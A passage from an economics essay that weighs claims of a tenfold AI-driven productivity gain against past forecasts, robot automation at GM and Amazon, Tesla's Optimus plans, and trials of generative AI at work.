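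The test favoured their method, though, because British growth fell once and then stayed low for more than a decade. That is ideal for a forecaster who assumes that the latest growth will continue. Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, acknowledge that methods of this kind adapt quickly after a break but have noisier errors. Such methods would do badly if British growth picked up, and it possibly has. Thwaites and Christensen argue that the official survey overstated the growth in hours worked, and that output per hour rose by 1.6 percent in the year to mid-2025 instead of falling by 0.5 percent. In October 2026 the OBR judged that recent GDP growth had been stronger than it expected and that the improvement would last, but left its forecast for TFP growth unchanged.

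### Which past to project

The common explanation for these failures is that forecasters project the recent rate forward. This fits the American cases, since the CBO's 1997 forecast of 1.2 percent was close to the 1.0 percent of the previous five years, and the 2004 and 2007 forecasts gave a lot of weight to the surge. It doesn't fit the OBR, which expected the old rate to return and would have done much better by projecting the recent one.

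In each case the forecast was an average of past growth, so it depended on which years were included. A long average takes years to reflect a change in growth, while a short one adjusts quickly but is no better at predicting the next change. If the CBO had used a two-year average, it would have forecast growth of about 1 percent a year at the start of 1997 and well over 3 percent at the end of 2003, and both forecasts would have been badly wrong.

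History suggests that changes in the rate of productivity growth are common. *Forecasting* puts British productivity growth at around 1 percent a year between 1800 and 1950 and 3 percent between 1950 and 1975, followed by a gradual decline. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, found that American productivity growth in one decade is a poor predictor of growth in the next. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom Corlett quotes, reached a similar conclusion from research on earlier surges: "Recent [productivity] performance is not a reliable guide". He inferred from this that slow growth does not rule out a surge, and by the same reasoning fast growth may not last.

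### Gordon's long forecast and the bet

In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon expected American output per hour to grow by 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040 and output per person by 0.8 percent. At the first rate, output per hour would rise by about 35 percent over the period, and a tenfold rise would take 193 years. He treated the surge of 1994–2004 as an exception and based his forecast on the slow years before and after it, then lowered it because education levels were rising more slowly. He thought electricity, running water and the car engine had changed life in ways that nobody could repeat.

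*The coming productivity growth* (2021) describes Gordon's view that the slow growth of recent decades is not a temporary dip. He points out that there was little growth before 1800 and says there may be little in the future.

Over the first ten years of Gordon's forecast, output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.7 percent a year. His forecast was for the whole economy, where productivity usually grows a little more slowly. Comparing the two rates therefore overstates his error, but he has still been too pessimistic so far.

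Gordon also bet on his forecast, in a wager registered on the website Long Bets. His opponent, Erik Brynjolfsson, had argued that measured productivity lags behind a new technology, and he bet that American productivity growth would speed up in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private nonfarm businesses grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. That threshold is modest, well below the average during the 1995–2004 surge and only 0.6 percentage points a year above Gordon's long-run forecast.

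Productivity growth since the start of 2020 has averaged roughly 2 percent a year, so Brynjolfsson is narrowly ahead with about three years to go. If that average is right, he will win as long as growth averages at least 1.4 percent in the remaining years, slightly less than in the 2010s. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports growth of 2.7 percent in 2024, close to the pace of the 1990s. Brynjolfsson has been careful not to claim victory, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of his co-authors.

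If Gordon lost the bet, that would be weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity. The pandemic closed restaurants and hotels, where output per hour is low, and this raised the national average in 2020 before much of the effect reversed. Many businesses also moved work online in a hurry, which Gordon accepted would help a little. Changes like these could easily make him lose by a fraction of a point. If he won, that wouldn't confirm his forecast for 2040 either, because a recession in 2029 might be enough to change the result.

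### Accenture and PwC

Consulting firms were meanwhile publishing much larger estimates. Accenture's *Why Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Growth* (2016) estimated that AI could double the yearly growth rates of 12 rich countries by 2035 and raise their labour productivity by up to 40 percent, compared with a world without it. For the United States, it projected growth of 4.6 percent in 2035 instead of 2.6 percent, and output per hour 35 percent higher. Accenture treated AI as a new factor of production beside labour and capital, and assumed that businesses would have fully absorbed it by 2035.

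PwC's *Sizing the Prize* estimated in 2017 that AI could make world GDP up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, larger in 2030. Higher productivity would provide $6.6 trillion of this, and the other $9.1 trillion would come from consumers buying more because AI had made products better or more personalised.

Both firms sell advice about adopting AI. They published estimates of what was possible, which are hard to prove wrong, but the estimates' dates allow a rough check.

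| | Promise | Pace needed from the start | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, US | output per hour 35% higher by 2035 | 1.6 points a year | about 0.7 points a year faster than in the 2010s, since mid-2022 |
| PwC, world | GDP up to 14% higher by 2030 | 1 point a year | world growth of about 3% a year, a little slower than in the 2010s |

If the gains Accenture forecast had come at an even pace, American output per hour would now be about 17 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Faster growth since mid-2022 has added about 3 percent, and it is doubtful that AI caused all of that. Accenture could still be right if most of the gains come in the last few years of its forecast period. Electricity followed a similar pattern, bringing factories little benefit for decades and then a great deal in the 1920s. PwC's forecast runs only to 2030, so world GDP would have to grow extraordinarily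 fast to meet it.

Accenture also got its baseline wrong for Britain. It projected that the British economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year without AI and 3.9 percent with it. The OBR now expects about 1.5 percent. Accenture had in effect assumed the same recovery as the official forecasters and then added the gains from AI.

Corlett pointed out a related conflict in 2017. The British government's industrial strategy described a technological revolution of unprecedented speed, while its official forecaster was cutting its forecast of productivity growth to 1.2 percent on the basis of past trends alone. If robots were about to do a large part of people's work, the same output would take fewer hours and productivity would soar. He thought at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong and would look laughable by 2030. So far the pessimists have been closer in Britain, though even they expected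 too much productivity growth.

Neither consulting firm promised anything near a tenfold gain. Accenture's largest figure was a rise of 40 percent over 19 years.

### How wide an honest range is

These forecasters all gave a central figure, and some gave a range based on the last few decades of one country's history. In a 2018 paper, *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus tried to measure the uncertainty properly. They asked a panel of growth experts for probabilities and compared the answers with a statistical model that ignores business cycles and uses only slow swings in growth. Their main forecast was that world GDP per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, growth has about a two in three chance of being between 1.0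 and 3.2 percent.

That sounds narrow, but over 90 years it compounds.

| Average growth, 2010–2100 | GDP per person in 2100 (2010 = 1) | Chance of at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.4 | 84% |
| 2.1% | 6.5 | 50% |
| 2.6% | 10 | about 1 in 3 |
| 3.2% | 17 | 16% |
| 5.2% | 100 | about 1 in 500 |

The chances come from applying a bell curve to the paper's two headline numbers. The last one is especially rough, since nobody can estimate the far end of such a distribution with confidence. They refer to GDP per person, which tracks output per hour only if people keep working about as much as they do now. On these figures, a tenfold gain by 2100 is quite ordinary. It needs growth only half a percentage point above the central forecast, and it would not require AI to do anything that earlier technologies didn't.

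In 2022 Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson published a more elaborate model, which used GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to forecast the next hundred years. Combining the countries gave a narrower range than studying each one alone, because countries tend to influence one another and some of the poorer ones catch up. The range for a century ahead was still very wide, partly because 118 years of data contain only one full century to compare a hundred-year forecast with.

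These methods, however, would not produce anything close to a tenfold gain within 20 years, which requires growth of 12 percent a year. China's growth per person was about 9 percent a year in its best two decades, when it was largely adopting technology that richer countries already had.

Whether this counts against Musk's claim depends on how much one trusts past data as a guide to what AI could do. A model built only on the years since 1900 will give almost no weight to growth much faster than any in those years. The experts in the 2018 survey could have allowed for something new, but they answered before ChatGPT existed. Their range is a good measure of how uncertain growth would be if AI's effect turned out to be like that of electricity or computers.

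## Industrial robots, warehouses and humanoid robots

Musk's tenfold gain depends on machines taking over physical work, and factories have used robots for some of this work since the 1960s. An industrial robot is usually a programmable arm, bolted to the floor, that welds, paints or moves parts. Carmakers were the first to buy robots in large numbers, and in the 1980s General Motors (GM) invested far more in them than its American rivals did.

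### General Motors in the 1980s

Roger Smith became GM's chief executive in 1981, when Japanese carmakers were winning American customers with small, reliable, cheap cars. He believed that robots could "do anything", according to the Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, and expected automated factories to build better small cars than competitors did, at lower cost. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Weber's *GM Centennial* (2008).

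Accounts usually put the cost of GM's automation drive at $40 billion to $45 billion. That figure seems to cover all of GM's capital spending on its car business, including new buildings, though most of it went on automation. In 1986 GM's finance chief pointed out that the $34.7 billion the company planned to spend over the next few years would have been enough to buy Toyota and Nissan.

GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in the mid-1980s with 260 robots. A University of Texas project that draws on press reports describes robots there that smashed cars, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere. Driverless carts kept breaking down. The monitoring computers produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots. Computer faults held some other GM plants to half their capacity.

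GM at first envisaged 4,000 robots for its "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, according to Armstrong and Shah in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. The axle plant that opened there had a little over 50. GM meant to run it with 42 hourly workers on two shifts and nobody on the third. The plant became able to switch from one axle design to another in under ten minutes, but it never ran unstaffed, and GM closed it in 1992.

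Robert Lutz, a former senior executive at several carmakers, thought GM had overlooked the people its machines would need. It got rid of assembly workers but then needed technicians who cost more, and its equipment was so expensive that it had to run at full capacity to pay for itself.

In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. These figures make GM look less productive than it was, because GM made over two thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought most of its parts from suppliers whose workers aren't in its total. MacDuffie and Pil (2012), in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, describe a fairer method. They count the hours of everyone in the assembly plant, including maintenance and office staff, but only for tasks that nearly every plant does. They leave out making seats and pressing body panels, because many plants buy those parts. They then adjust for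 the size of the car and its optional extras.

A plant in Fremont, California, shows how much GM could have gained without the robots. GM closed it in 1982, when it was among the company's worst. Toyota reopened it in 1984 as a joint venture with GM called NUMMI, and 85 percent of the workers NUMMI hired had worked there before. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports MIT researcher John Krafcik's calculations of the hours of work per car at this plant, before and after it reopened, and at two others. The adjusted column allows for differences in the cars, in workers' breaks and in how much of the welding was automatic.

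| Plant | Hours per car | Adjusted hours per car |
|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 |
| NUMMI, 1986 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Toyota Takaoka, Japan | 18.0 | 18.0 |

(The adjusted Fremont figure is the sum of its hourly and salaried parts, because the printed total doesn't match them.) On the adjusted figures, output per hour rose by about half with largely the same workers. Toyota put workers into teams that wrote and revised their own detailed instructions, and let them stop the line when they saw a fault, rather than filling the plant with new machines. Fear of unemployment may also have helped. Two in five of the workers GM had laid off were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and some told Adler that managers exploited this fear.

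The larger study that grew out of Krafcik's work suggests that automation saved labour, and saved much more in plants that had also reorganised. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, sorted 62 plants around the world by how many production steps machines did and by whether the plant was "lean", meaning that it kept few spare parts and relied on trained teams to solve problems. The table gives average hours per car.

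| | Traditional organisation | Lean organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 41 | 35 |
| More automation | 30 | 22 |

Automation alone was associated with 37 percent more output per hour, and lean organisation alone with 17 percent. Plants with both produced 86 percent more, which is short of a doubling but above the 60 percent expected if the two advantages simply multiplied. The lean, low-automation group contained very few plants, and the study covers only one point in time, so well-run companies may just have been better at everything. Still, the pattern matches David's finding that electric motors raised productivity most where firms had reorganised work around them.

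### The effect of robots across 17 countries

To measure the effect of robots beyond the car industry, the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined whether productivity grew faster in industries and countries where companies added more robots. *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) describes their data, which cover 14 industries, most of them in manufacturing, in 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007.

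A simple comparison of robot use and productivity could reverse cause and effect, because a booming industry has more money for robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore predicted each industry's robot use from the kind of work people did in it before robots were common. An industry with a lot of welding and lifting was likely to go on to adopt robots whether or not it boomed. Graetz and Michaels then measured how productivity varied with predicted robot use alone.

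Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about a sixth of the total in the countries studied. Total factor productivity also rose, and prices fell. Robots didn't significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

A gain of 0.36 percentage points a year adds up to about 5 percent over the 14 years. At that rate, robots alone would take about 640 years to raise output per hour tenfold.

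Robots probably raised productivity before 2007, but by nearer 0.2 points a year than 0.4. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), in *Robots at work?*, point out that some industries in the sample hardly used robots, so comparing car factories with farms or power companies also picks up every other difference between them. When they looked only at manufacturing, the effect on labour productivity halved, and the effect on wages changed from positive to negative. Even the halved effect appears only after adjusting for changes in the make-up of the workforce. An earlier version of their paper, *Robots at work*, found no effect for 2008–2015.

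### Five million robots

Factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, which brought the number in use to 5 million, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. The density figures in the last column are for 2024 and come from The Robot Report and Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*.

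| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

China's figures show how much robot density rankings depend on workforce estimates. The International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) put China at 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, ahead of Germany and Japan. The federation then switched to newer official figures for the size of China's manufacturing workforce, which cut the density to 166 for the same number of robots. The foreword's world average of 177 would fall to about 133 with the new Chinese workforce figures.

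South Korea has one robot for every eight factory workers, four times the American density. But its output per hour across the whole economy is well below America's, partly because most workers in both countries work outside factories.

### Counting all the labour

Reports about highly automated factories often give the speed of the line instead of output per worker. Line speed doesn't measure labour productivity because it leaves out the hours people work. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that now also builds cars, uses more than 700 robots at its Beijing car factory and finishes a car every 76 seconds, according to *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers*. In 1970, GM's plant in Lordstown, Ohio, could build a car every 36 seconds with 26 robots and a great many people.

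Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, estimates that assembling a vehicle takes 50 to 70 percent fewer hours than in the 1980s, the Miami Herald reports. By that estimate, output per hour has doubled or tripled in about 40 years, which is roughly 2 to 3 percent a year, in one of the most automated industries. Some of that gain may not be real, because a carmaker that buys finished seats and dashboards moves hours to its suppliers rather than eliminating them.

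The figure for Amazon's warehouses is much more impressive. In 2025, when the company had about a million robots, the Wall Street Journal calculated that the number of packages per employee that Amazon ships itself had risen from about 175 in 2015 to about 3,870. Taken at face value, that is a 22-fold gain in ten years.

Most of the 22-fold rise in packages per Amazon employee has little to do with robots. Amazon had about 230,000 employees in 2015, so 175 packages per employee comes to about 40 million, a small fraction of what it sold. Parcel companies and the post office delivered nearly all the rest. The figure rose mainly because Amazon took over its own deliveries, using several hundred thousand contractors' drivers who don't count as its employees. Amazon's sales per employee fell from about $460,000 in 2015 to about $410,000 in 2024, even before adjusting for inflation, though sales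 are a rough measure too, since they include groceries and cloud computing. The robots probably save labour inside the warehouses, but the 22-fold figure can't show how much. A proper measure would divide all the parcels Amazon sells by all the hours worked to supply them, including those of drivers, repair crews and the people who built the robots.

### Humanoid robots at work

Industrial robots mostly stay in one place and repeat one job, in a space that engineers have arranged around them. A humanoid robot has arms, hands and usually legs, so in principle it could replace a worker without anyone rebuilding the workplace. If that worked, firms could skip the slow reorganisation that delayed the gains from electric motors.

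There is no reliable count of humanoid robots doing paid work. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, most of them Chinese, and many went to laboratories, schools and shows. Production has grown since, but the number doing paid work in late 2026 is probably still in the thousands, compared with 5 million industrial robots.

Most of the paid work humanoid robots do is moving things. Toyota signed a commercial deal this year to use Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, at its car plant in Ontario. BMW is extending a pilot of humanoid robots from South Carolina to Leipzig.

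The South Carolina pilot produced some of the few public numbers on speed. Figure, the Californian company that supplied the robots, reported in 2025 that they had loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of running time, or 72 parts an hour. The job called for three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The robots therefore averaged a little over half the required rate, though they may have spent some of the time waiting for the line. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, told the Financial Times that its latest model was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. Both companies benefit from good numbers, so these are more likely to be too high than too low.

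### Tesla's targets and deliveries

Tesla has the most ambitious plans for humanoids. The table compares what Musk has said about Optimus with what had happened by early December 2026.

| When Musk said it | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | several thousand built in 2025, doing useful work by the end of the year | a few dozen a week as late as spring 2026 |
| January 2025 | deliveries to other companies from about the second half of 2026 | none; the target is now around the end of 2027 |
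| October 2026 | 1 million a year, in a year or longer | several hundred a week in August 2026 |
| December 2026 | a very useful robot, made at scale, around the last quarter of 2027 | not yet due |

In less than two years, Tesla has pushed back the date for delivering Optimus robots to outside customers by more than a year. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reports that weekly output rose roughly tenfold between the spring and August, and that managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and the version Tesla means to sell still has to pass stricter tests.

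Most of the equipment for a Tesla line that could make a million Optimus robots a year is in place at Fremont, in the plant that once housed NUMMI. Musk said that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla left Optimus production capacity blank in its latest quarterly report and gave no figures for output or orders (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk forecast that Optimus could eventually provide about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue. It provides none today, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

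### Hands, batteries and wear

In October 2026, Musk listed the unsolved problems as the robot's AI, its mechanical design, and making sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use. He agreed that the hand is the hardest part, explaining that fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate things yet survive constant rubbing, and that a robot's skin doesn't heal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

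Humanoid robots are hard to make reliable partly because they have so many parts, about 10,000 in the case of Optimus. If each part failed on average once in a thousand years, and any failure stopped the robot, it would break down ten times a year, or about once every five weeks.

Mistakes also have to be rare. A robot that places 72 parts an hour and gets 99 percent of them right makes a mistake about every 80 minutes. If someone has to walk over and fix each one, the robot saves much less labour than it seems to.

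Humanoids typically run for two to five hours on a charge, because a bigger battery adds weight, and moving that weight takes more power. Battery life is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. UBTech's robot can swap its own battery in about three minutes, and a robot that stands at one bench could stay plugged in.

Recent AI models are changing what robots can attempt. The robots at Lordstown in 1970 stored the exact position of each weld and returned to it, so they welded in the wrong spot if the car body was out of place. Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into joint movements. The models learn from recordings of people doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and from the robot's own practice. A robot trained this way can look for a box that has moved, or try again when it drops something.

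Language models could learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot movements. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If 20,000 robots practised for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, they would produce nearly 100 million hours of experience a year. That might be enough to teach general skills, though nobody knows how much is needed. The calculation also assumes that the robots' hands would last that long. In October Musk said that Tesla was still working through problems with the design of the AI.

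Better software can make up for some weaknesses in the hardware, for instance by making the grip gentler, but it can't stop gears from wearing out, so robot hands may well take longer to develop than the AI.

### The cost of a useful hour

A robot's price says little about whether it is cheaper than a person. What matters is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost per useful hour = (price ÷ lifetime hours + upkeep per hour + supervision per hour) ÷ speed relative to a person

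Electricity adds little to the cost of a robot, since one that uses 500 watts needs only about 6 cents of power an hour. Reliable figures for the other inputs don't exist yet, so the three cases below are assumptions, ranging from an early robot to one about as good as Musk hopes for. In each case, supervisors and technicians cost $50 an hour.

| | Early robot | Decent robot | Very good robot |
|---|---|---|---|
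| Price | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Lifetime | 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| Hours of work a year | 2,000 | 4,800 | 7,000 |
| Upkeep a year, share of price | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Robots per supervisor | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Speed relative to a person | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| **Cost per useful hour** | **$113** | **$8.40** | **$1.40** |
| **Human hours behind 100 useful hours** | **167** | **13** | **2** |

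The early robot's purchase price works out to $25 an hour, and upkeep and supervision add $10 each. The total of $45 an hour is about what an American factory worker costs with benefits, but the robot works at 40 percent of a person's speed, so the same work costs two and a half times as much.

The decent robot would be far cheaper than an American worker, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If its hands wore out every month and a new pair cost $5,000, the cost per useful hour would rise from $8.40 to about $24.

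The last row counts all the labour, as a measure of productivity should. It assumes that two thirds of the spending on the robot and its upkeep goes to wages, at $50 an hour, for the people who make and repair it. On that basis, the early robot uses more human labour than it replaces, which is roughly what Lutz thought had happened at GM. The decent robot multiplies output per human hour by about 7.6 in the work it takes over, and the very good one by nearly 50.

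The speed-up formula implies that output per hour across the economy would rise by about 21 percent if decent robots took over a fifth of all work. Even very good robots would have to take over 92 percent of all work to produce a tenfold gain. The gains would be larger if people bought more of what robots made cheaper.

### Working around the clock and building more robots

Optimists argue that robots don't sleep and can help to build more robots. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker works about 40 of them, so a robot that never stopped would work 4.2 times as many hours. This presumably accounts for most of Musk's claim that each humanoid would produce five times as much as a human worker. A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, does the work of 1.75 people at half a person's speed and 3.5 people at full speed.

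Extra hours are worth most where buildings and machines now stand idle at night. A factory that runs one shift could more than triple its output without a new building. Hospitals and steelworks already run all night, so robots there would save labour without adding output, and there is little demand at night for services such as haircuts. Night work also needs reliable machines. If a robot needs help every 80 minutes, someone has to stay and watch it. GM never managed to run its unstaffed third shift.

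Fanuc, a large Japanese manufacturer, already makes its robot arms mostly with other robots, but this hasn't led to explosive growth in robot numbers. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025. At that pace, a stock of 5 million would take over 60 years to reach a billion. Customer demand limits growth, because someone has to find a suitable job for each robot and arrange the workplace around it. Humanoids that could do any job would remove much of that limit.

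The optimists have a good case that labour need not hold back robot production. On the assumptions above, making a decent robot takes about 670 hours of work, counting all its parts, and the robot does 3,840 useful hours a year. It could therefore do the work of building nearly six more robots a year, if it could do every job involved, from mining to chipmaking. Growth models in which capital multiplies itself start from this idea. Even without robots building robots, about 33 million full-time workers, roughly a tenth of today's manufacturing workforce, could build a billion of them in ten years. At $50,000 each, the robots would cost about 4 percent of world output a year.

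The harder part is increasing production fast enough. If manufacturers started at 20,000 robots a year and doubled output every year, they would need about 16 years to build a billion, even if none wore out. Doing it in ten years would mean more than tripling production every year. The supply of each of the 10,000 parts would have to grow as quickly, because a shortage of any one would limit output. A million humanoids need many millions of precision gears, and when a shareholder raised this in December, Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make them. He also said that today's chip suppliers can't make enough chips for Optimus. Tesla plans its own chip factory and expects it to reach volume production in late 2028.

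## Generative AI in call centres and offices: from trials to payrolls

Humanoid robots will need years of factory building before they can reach many workplaces, but generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, needs only a computer and a subscription. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it famous, came out in November 2022. Two years later, 64 percent of Danish workers in 11 mostly office-based occupations had used a chatbot at work. Researchers have measured how such tools affect single tasks and, in Denmark, have also studied whether they have affected pay.

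### A tool that passed on experts' habits

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents who provided customer support by text chat at a large software company. An AI tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Events that affected everyone at once, such as a buggy software release, would not distort this comparison.

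Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average (14 percent in the first version of the paper). New and less-skilled agents gained 30 to 35 percent. The most experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

This pattern probably arose because the tool passed on what good agents know. Experienced agents know things that aren't in any manual, such as which question to ask first when a customer can't log in. The tool had learned these habits from past conversations, so newcomers could see a good reply on the screen in their first week instead of working it out over several months. Experts already knew most of what the tool suggested.

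Two findings support this explanation. An analysis of the chats suggested that less-skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. And when the tool broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, so they seem to have learned something rather than just pasted in replies. Customers were also friendlier and asked for a manager less often, and agents were less likely to quit, according to the original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023). Lower turnover saves the company the cost of training replacements, a gain that issues per hour doesn't capture.

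The gain from spreading experts' habits is limited, though, by how far experts outperform the average worker. If the best agents resolve 50 percent more issues per hour than the average agent, a tool that brought everyone up to their level would raise the call centre's output per hour by 50 percent. A tenfold gain would require the software to resolve most issues without an agent.

A newer experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had similar results but a less clear benefit. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), agents with AI replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, so customers had less to type and gave higher ratings. But customers contacted the company again about as often as before, so the agents may not have solved many more problems. The tool also seems to have disrupted how top performers worked.

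### Trials with writers and consultants

The best-known early trials tested people on short professional tasks. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases, and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, equivalent to finishing 67 percent more tasks per hour, and graders who didn't know who had used it rated their work 18 percent higher. Weaker writers gained most. Two weeks later, those who had used ChatGPT in the trial were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their real jobs.

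Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, giving some of them GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it completed 12 percent more of them, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated 40 percent higher. On a task beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without it to get the right answer. Alex Imas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, that they trusted the model's confident but wrong answers.

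Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged frontier". It limits employers' gains because staff have to know which side a task is on, and the AI's answers may look equally good on both.

These trials are now mostly of historical interest because they tested chatbots from 2023, and models have improved enormously since then. Trials that appeared in 2026 used better models, but not the newest ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in late 2025. Participants read an email from a boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

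AI raised the scores of less-educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more-educated participants by 0.83. If scores follow a bell curve, the average less-educated person with AI did better than almost nine in ten of their peers without it. The gap between the two groups shrank by three quarters. When the researchers then took the assistant away and asked more questions about the same problem, people who had used it did no worse than the rest. But the main result measures quality, so it doesn't convert into output per hour.

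There is less evidence on agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of work on their own. Imas wrote in March 2026 that it was too early for their effect to appear in the data.

### Typical gains and publication bias

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, productivity gains usually range from 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and from 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers at both ends. Controlled studies probably find larger gains because researchers pick a task that suits the tool, tell people to use it and often train them.

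An average of published results can still be too high if weak results go unpublished. A small trial gives an imprecise estimate, so its result has to be large to be statistically significant. If researchers and journals prefer significant results, they will leave out the small trials that found little.

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, checked 45 studies for publication bias. Their preferred average was a 17 percent gain on the task. They then fitted a line through the results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, which lowered the average to 7.4 percent. Statisticians often repeat this step using the square of each study's standard error (a measure of its imprecision), on the theory that bias doesn't grow in proportion to the standard error itself. This second estimate was 16.7 percent.

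Coupé and Wu conclude that there is little evidence of serious bias. That seems a little generous, because the calculation that gives 7.4 percent fits the data better by the criterion they use elsewhere to choose between models. The true average may therefore be well below 17 percent. In the 20 studies that gave a percentage in their abstract, that figure averaged 33 percent. Gains in quantity, such as speed, averaged about 22 percent, while gains in quality averaged 8 percent and could be due to chance.

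Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In this much larger review, too, smaller experiments reported larger effects, although a separate test showed no sign of missing studies.

They also found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so this result is less certain. But it suggests that the usual way of using AI, in which a person and a chatbot work on the same task, is often not the best.

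### Danish pay records

Trials measure AI's effect on a task over minutes or weeks. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for its effect on whole jobs over two years. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should have an early effect, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers.

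Workers who had used chatbots said they saved about 3 percent of their working hours on average. The figure varied widely between occupations.

| Occupation | Working hours saved | Users who save over an hour on days they use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.1% | 33% |
| Software development | 5.6% | 27% |
| Customer support | 3.0% | 12% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 13% |
| Accountants | 1.6% | 9% |
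| Teachers | 0.7% | 8% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 16% |

The averages are low partly because most people didn't use chatbots every day. Humlum and Vestergaard counted "more than an hour" as 90 minutes. Saving that much every day amounts to 19 percent of an eight-hour day, but saving it once a week amounts to less than 4 percent of the working week. Danish customer-support staff saved 3 percent of their time, while the agents in the American call centre resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, which is equivalent to saving 13 percent of the time spent on each issue.

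These are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a trial that Imas describes, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

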